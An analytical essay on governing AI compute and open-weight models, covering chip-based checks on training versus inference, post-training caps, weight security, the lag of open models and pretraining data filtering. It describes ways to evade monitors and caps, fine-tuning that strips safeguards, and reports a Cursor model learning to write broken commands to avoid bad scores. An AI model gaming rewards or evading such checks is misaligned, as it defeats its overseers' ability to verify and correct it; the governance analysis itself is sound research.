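A data centre that learned from every token would do two to four times as much arithmetic as one that only answered questions. A regulator who knew exactly how many tokens it had handled might notice the difference. But a data centre may learn from only a small selection of its tokens. If it later trained all the model's weights on 1% of them, it would do only 3% more arithmetic, which an ordinary change in the number of customers could easily hide.

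### One run or a million small ones

Suppose somebody uses a model with 70 billion weights to handle a million tokens a day, which is plausible for a programmer whose AI agent reads a lot of code. If the model learns from all of them, a year of training takes:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^6 × 365 ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP

This would take about 650 years to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training in MIRI's proposed agreement. Now suppose a service learns from a trillion tokens a day:

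6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day

The service would pass the same limit in just under six hours. But a million such programmers would together use a trillion tokens a day, so the chips do the same amount of training whether the company trains a separate copy for each programmer or one model on all their tokens.

| Limit | One user's copy | One model learning from a million users |
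|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's level for approval | 65 years | 34 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's cap on post-training | 650 years | 5.7 hours |
| 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU's one-third rule for this model | 14,000 years | 5 days |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 610,000 years | 7 months |

(The EU's rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model, and the California figures include the original training.)

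A rule that counts each copy separately would let the operator perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training a year without any copy coming near a limit. This may be reasonable if the copies stay separate, because no single model benefits from all that training. But the operator could later combine the adapters into the shared model, or use what the copies had learned to train a new model. A regulator would then need to know which updates had contributed to which model. The flexHEG log is designed to add up these contributions, though its design would also delay the use of outside data such as users' messages.

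The regulator would also have to decide whether the count ever resets to zero. Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor says only that each cycle uses "billions of tokens". If that means five billion, training a model this size for one cycle would take about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI would require approval.

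If the count restarted with every release, the company could continue indefinitely without seeking approval. If the count never restarted and the company released a version every five hours, it would pass the approval level in a little over two days and the 10^23 cap in about three weeks.

A permanent count would stop a company from evading the limit by dividing a large run into small ones. But a model updated for years only to keep up with new software would eventually exceed the limit too. A yearly limit would be less likely to do this, but a patient developer could use the full allowance every year.

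### Checking that chips only run models

An agreement to halt training would be much easier to accept if people could keep using the models they already had. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its inspectors limit the connections between chips, the rate of calculation or the speed of memory to allow inference but not training.

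Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the first of these on four GPUs in two servers. Copies of a model that train together have to keep exchanging their proposed changes to the weights, while copies that answer questions have little to exchange. In one comparison, traffic between the servers was about a gigabyte a second during training and about ten kilobytes a second during inference, a 100,000-fold difference.

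Generating text, images and video all stayed below the proposed limit of one megabyte a second, although images came close at 700 kilobytes a second. Another test used DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone and only occasionally combines its changes with the others'. Leaving 500 steps between exchanges cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still went far over the limit and set off the alarm.

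These results are encouraging for a ban on large training runs. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the limit might not catch LoRA or reinforcement learning, and wouldn't stop training inside one group of chips. Online learning can use all three. Their prototype is also easy to fool because it relies on the owner's machines to report the traffic.

Loading a model onto the chips also breaks the data-transfer limit, so the proposal would allow exceptions for occasional large transfers. With frequent updates, these transfers would no longer be occasional. At one megabyte a second, a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take 39 hours to arrive, so a company that released a new version every five hours would need an exception each time. A 26-megabyte adapter would take 26 seconds and need no exception.

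In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a more thorough check. Inspectors would attach recording devices to the network cables in a data centre. The owner would keep the recordings, and the inspectors would receive only hashes of them, which would prevent the owner from altering the recordings later. Inspectors could then pick recordings at random and have the owner feed them into a sealed computer, which would repeat the work and report only whether the work followed the rules. Cankaya wants the system to work with existing chips and to cost less than 10% of the chips' cost, ideally less than 1%.

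Cankaya doesn't think it is enough to know what share of a data centre's computing goes to training. The paper's example rules would require developers to record every saved version of a model and get approval for an AI system before using it, even internally. A model that never changes is, in principle, simple to check by repetition. The sealed computer loads the approved weights, receives the same question and should produce the same answer.

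For a model that learns, the computer needs the exact weights that produced the original answer. It must also repeat a sample of the training to establish that those weights came from an approved model through permitted updates. Releases every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year. A million users with adapters that changed every night would produce a million versions a day. A regulator could not approve each version, so it would have to approve the way the model learned.

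Other proposals supply parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world, but does not specify which work to allow. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that hardware could certify within two to three years that a particular model produced a particular answer, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a feature. Such a certificate could identify the current version of a changing model, but someone would still have to find out whether that version was safe.

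A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring models in inference-only data centres to stay frozen. Customers would lose the benefits of a model that learned from them, and the larger those benefits turned out to be, the more reason companies would have to oppose the rule. But if a rule allows some training, Barnett notes, monitors have to verify that only approved work is running. Where governments don't trust the monitors, they might have to demand full access to the work or switch the chips off, which would also end the permitted use.

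These checks all apply only to monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a check on what models are doing would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster, because inference needs relatively few chips. Small-scale learning also needs few chips, so checks on it would face the same problem.

### Approvals that go out of date

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, is more concerned about laws than chips. A law that covers models above a compute threshold relies on the original training being a fair guide to what a model can do. If models change with use, there may be "at least as many models as there are users", and a safety test before release covers only the version that everyone started with. A pharmaceutical company's copy might gradually gain a dangerous ability without anyone intending it.

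The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software. Some users object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals with good reasons for asking. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it gradually learns to give in when they object, even when they are lying. The original test result then no longer holds, even though nobody attacked the model.

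Cursor has already seen milder versions of this. It had been discarding examples in which Composer tried to use a tool but wrote an invalid command. Jackson and colleagues found that the model learned to write broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a bad score. At another point the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the number of edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the rewards. A gradual loss of caution about rare but dangerous requests would be much harder to spot than these faults, which were harmless and easy to measure.

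The Oxford group suggests logging what a model learns and testing it again once it has moved a certain distance from the version that passed. How well this works depends heavily on how distance is measured. Chips could easily compare the old and new weights, but Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers, so a small change in the weights may have a large effect. Comparing behaviour would be more informative but take more computation. If tests are frequent, a model that learns from everything it sees could also learn to recognise them.

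Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose ordinary use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change but may have had no way of noticing it. The original developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. AI labs are convenient to regulate at present because they generally have both expertise and control.

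### Whether large companies will do most of the learning

More hopefully, the companies with the most users may also be the easiest to supervise. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh expects being ahead to bring larger rewards once models learn from use, because the best model will attract the most users, whose feedback will improve it further. Cursor's experience partly supports this, since users' reactions are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of them.

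A company that learned from a trillion tokens a day would also be hard to hide. The training alone would need about 12,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, and Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a data centre with 10,000. Dwarkesh suggests inspecting such companies monthly or quarterly instead of checking a model once before release. This seems sensible, though a model updated every five hours would go through nearly 150 versions between monthly inspections.

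If Dwarkesh is right, online learning might even strengthen the case for governing large data centres. A published model would fall behind as soon as the company's own version learned something new, so people with more computing power would keep their lead, as Aarne and Petrie expect. But anyone who stole a later version would get everything it had learned up to then.

Dwarkesh also thinks personal copies will be expensive to run, because each would generate too few texts at once to use a chip well. He estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 should ideally process more than 2,400 sequences of text at once, and that one person running a private copy might waste over 99% of the chip's potential. Adapters are the exception, because thousands of people can share the original weights and each add a small file.

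This penalty would discourage a business from giving every customer a full copy, but it would hinder the hostile group much less. At 40% of its peak, an H100 could process a million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. If working alone made this a hundred times slower, it would take a little under ten hours. Training an adapter on those tokens would avoid the slowdown and take another 12 minutes. One private H100 could therefore run the model all day and update it every night.

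## What chip control can still achieve once weights are copied

Chip controls are least effective against someone who has both a copy of the weights and a private chip. Many people have only one of these, and a regulator's remaining options depend on which one they lack.

| | Governed chips | Ungoverned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer has the weights | The developer can refuse customers and training jobs. The chips can keep the weights encrypted, and inspectors can check large runs. | The developer can still refuse customers, but the weights are only as safe as its own security. Outsiders have to trust what it says about its training. |
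| Anyone can copy the weights | The chips or their operators can limit the size of a run and the scale of use. Cloud companies can check who is asking. Small changes get through. | No technical control remains except what the developer built into the weights. The rest is law, policing and defence against attacks. |

A model can move from the top row to the bottom row overnight, and it can't move back. Chips come under control much more slowly, as owners replace old ones.

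### How far copies have spread

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it in March 2026. One server may download the same file many times, so this isn't a count of people. But a hostile group needs only one copy, which it can share without using Hugging Face.

Many people download models that someone has already modified. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models fine-tuned on example answers received 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models with further pre-training 16%, and models whose weights were rounded to save memory 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models modified two or more times. A regulator who tracked only the original releases would miss a large share of what people use.

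Raw counts of modified models can be misleading because some of these models may have no users. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts a modified model only if people have downloaded it more than five times. Even so, Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. The hostile group may therefore not need to train anything, because someone else has already posted a model with its safeguards disabled.

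A developer can also lose control of weights it never meant to publish. Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

### Large runs and large-scale use

Governed chips are most useful against changes as big as Cursor's. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model Cursor started from, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If Cursor supplied 85% of the total computation for Composer 2.5, its own share was:

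5.8 × 10^24 × (0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak would need just over three months for this, and longer if reinforcement learning left many of them idle. Governments could probably find a data centre of that size. A cap on post-training could therefore stop a company, and might stop a government, from turning a public model into a much stronger one in secret. A run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would be harder to detect, because 100 chips could finish it in about six weeks and inspectors might never notice so few.

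The cap also works only while nobody publishes the result. If one company not covered by the rules makes the change and releases the weights, everyone else can get the new ability just by downloading them.

Chip controls can also limit how many copies of a model somebody runs at once. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests models on simulated company networks that they try to break into. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. For a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, a full attempt takes:

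2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP

A server with eight H100s running at 10% of peak speed, which is realistic for generating text, would finish one attempt in a little over two hours, or about 11 a day and 4,000 a year. Someone with 10,000 servers could make 40 million attempts a year, so controls that limited each attacker to one server would greatly reduce the scale of an automated campaign.

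A criminal gang may not need more than 4,000 attempts. AISI put the cost of one attempt at $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far into the network. The comparable closed models cost $85 per attempt. At those prices, 4,000 attempts would cost $184,000 with GLM-5.2 and less than $5,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would probably take more attempts. A limit on scale would matter more to a government that wanted hundreds of thousands of AI agents working at once on surveillance or on building better AI.

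### Rented machines and fine-tuning services

The largest open models no longer fit on the hardware that most people own. According to Tunguz (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 H100s. That is more than the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored, though the model would fit on 16 H200s, which have more memory.

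Most people who want to change a model like this have to rent computing power, and the company they rent from can ask them questions. A fine-tuning service can see more of the work than a company that only rents out machines, because it handles the training data. It can also test the new model before the customer uses it and keep the finished weights on its own servers.

Testing the finished model is probably the most valuable of these checks. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have used fine-tuning services to bring out harmful behaviour in models. The experiment that Gomes cites used ten examples, which a reviewer could easily overlook. Testing the model afterwards could catch the damage even if the data looked innocent, provided the service tested for the right behaviour. Gomes lists repeated safety tests after modification among the software measures that should accompany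 hardware controls.

If a company refuses to let a customer modify a model, the refusal is final only if the model is closed. A customer who wants to modify an open model can go to a less careful company or buy a server. Checks on chip rental therefore work best against people who need the biggest models, don't own enough hardware and can't find a provider that skips the checks. This group probably includes many amateurs but few governments.

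### Keeping unreleased weights on approved chips

Governed chips could help keep closed models closed. In outline, the scheme would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the chips that trained them.
2. Another chip sends a signed attestation that it has an approved design and that nobody has tampered with it.
3. If the attestation is valid, the developer's system sends the key in a form that only that chip can read.
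4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected enclosure, and encrypts whatever it sends to its neighbours.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that the encrypted links they propose between chips would also protect weights during training. Such a scheme could have prevented the LLaMA leak, because the approved researchers would have used the model on approved chips without ever holding a file they could pass on.

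Since a thief needs to break into only one chip, the danger grows with the number of chips that run the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of giving up the weights:

chance of a theft in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(number of chips)

With 1,000 chips the chance is 1%, with 10,000 it is nearly 10%, and with 100,000 it is 63%. A developer could keep its most dangerous model on a few well-guarded machines, but those machines couldn't serve millions of customers.

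Inspections help less against weight theft than against forbidden training. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governed chips could log every time they are switched off, and that owners would have to explain the gaps. Inspectors who found a suspicious gap halfway through a secret five-month training run could still stop the run, but if they found one after a theft, they would learn only that the weights had already been copied.

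The scheme would mainly stop hackers who break into ordinary servers, customers who want to copy what they rent, and trusted users who share too freely. It wouldn't stop an employee with authority over the keys or a developer that chose to publish the weights.

### How long the lead lasts

Guarding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until an open-weight model catches up. Several groups have measured how long that takes, usually by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as the best open one.

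In AISI's tests on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model from four months earlier, but about six months behind overall.

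Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a later result for GLM-5.3. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
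| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, for 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. The hacking results don't show a steady trend. The lag seems to have shrunk between 2025 and the summer of 2026, but Epoch AI's October figure is near the top of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests.

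When the best models are improving quickly, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60. According to NIST (2026), Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

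Abilities take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, since developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that a single such card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, which would be nearly two years after closed models reached the same level at hacking.

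On these figures, a new ability becomes available within about half a year to anyone who can rent or buy a few servers, and after one or two years to anyone with a good gaming PC. The PC's owner could probably fine-tune the model too.

### Whether the lead protects anyone

Aarne and Petrie argue that people with more computing power will stay ahead and use their lead to build defences for everyone. The measurements support the first claim. Closed models still lead in all of these comparisons, and The Decoder reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones at hacking throughout CAISI's records since early 2025, though both have improved.

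There is less reason to think that the lead protects other people. Better models find more security flaws, which helps defenders, but a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models, but this didn't matter because the hardest part was finding the flaw, which the fix had already revealed. Defenders benefit from a better model only if they can install its fixes before attackers can use them to build attacks.

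Defenders may also need open models. When Hugging Face was attacked in 2026, it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, who thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

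Both can be right. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and plenty of computing power, so it could use a downloaded model during an attack. The hospital that fine-tuned a model on its doctors' notes may have nobody who could do the same. A six-month lead gives Hugging Face time to prepare but may do very little for the hospital.

### Protection built into the weights

If neither chip controls nor a lead in ability can protect against a public model, the remaining technical option is to release a model that is hard to misuse even after fine-tuning. Most attempts train a finished model to refuse or to suppress what it knows. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best withstand only several hundred when others test them.

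A developer could instead keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and removed text connected with biological weapons before training the others.

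The filter flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a technical list, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest version discarded every flagged document. A gentler version, used in the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small language model trained on experts' labels to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

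O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned by asking about biology that is related to weapons but itself harmless. The original multiple-choice test was easy to cheat on, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tried a version in which the model couldn't compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than guessing on it. The filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

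They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly weakened the added safeguards but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge. Without filtering, a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes could remove its protections by accident.

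The full attack took about 17 hours on two H200s. By the usual formula, it needed:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

So even this unusually durable safeguard was tested against only a small training run, almost 800 times below the level at which MIRI would require approval. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could cheaply run more. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle. Making the harmless test questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

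Filtering could still make chip controls more useful if it raised the compute needed for harmful changes towards a level that inspectors can detect. Nobody has tested this on a large model. If a 70-billion-parameter model also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, an attacker would need more than 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or nearly four days on one H100. If it instead resisted fine-tuning equal to the same share of its original training, the attacker would need about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or more than three months on one H100. That is long enough for a monitored chip to attract attention, though someone with 16 private H100s could finish in a week.

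*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models, but the largest of those had only 1.8 billion parameters.

Filtering also has limits that more scale is unlikely to fix. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it well, so a model connected to a search engine may get back much of what the filter removed. An additional safeguard helped, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. They add that someone who can find the information by searching may gain little from the model.

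Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from relatively few documents. It works poorly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests, because a model can pick these up from almost anything. People can also change a model's behaviour without training it.

Results from commercial models are mixed too. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. They also doubt how well filtering can deal with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering out everything about security flaws would make a model safer to release but useless to the people who repair them. Open models have caused the most concern over hacking, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed it to help develop attacks.

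A developer doesn't have to give everyone the same model, however. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The suggestion is meant for closed models, but it would suit governed chips well. A developer could publish the weights of the filtered version, and hospitals and hobbyists would probably never notice the difference. The complete version could stay encrypted on approved hardware, where security researchers or vaccine laboratories could apply to use it.

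This would depend on knowing how dangerous the filtered version could become after others modify it. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates filtering and full-access audits as two of the most important safeguards for open models. In these audits, testers get the weights before release and fine-tune them as an attacker would. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models for hacking risk would be an obvious place to require such audits, but The Next Web says they reportedly covered only certain closed models.
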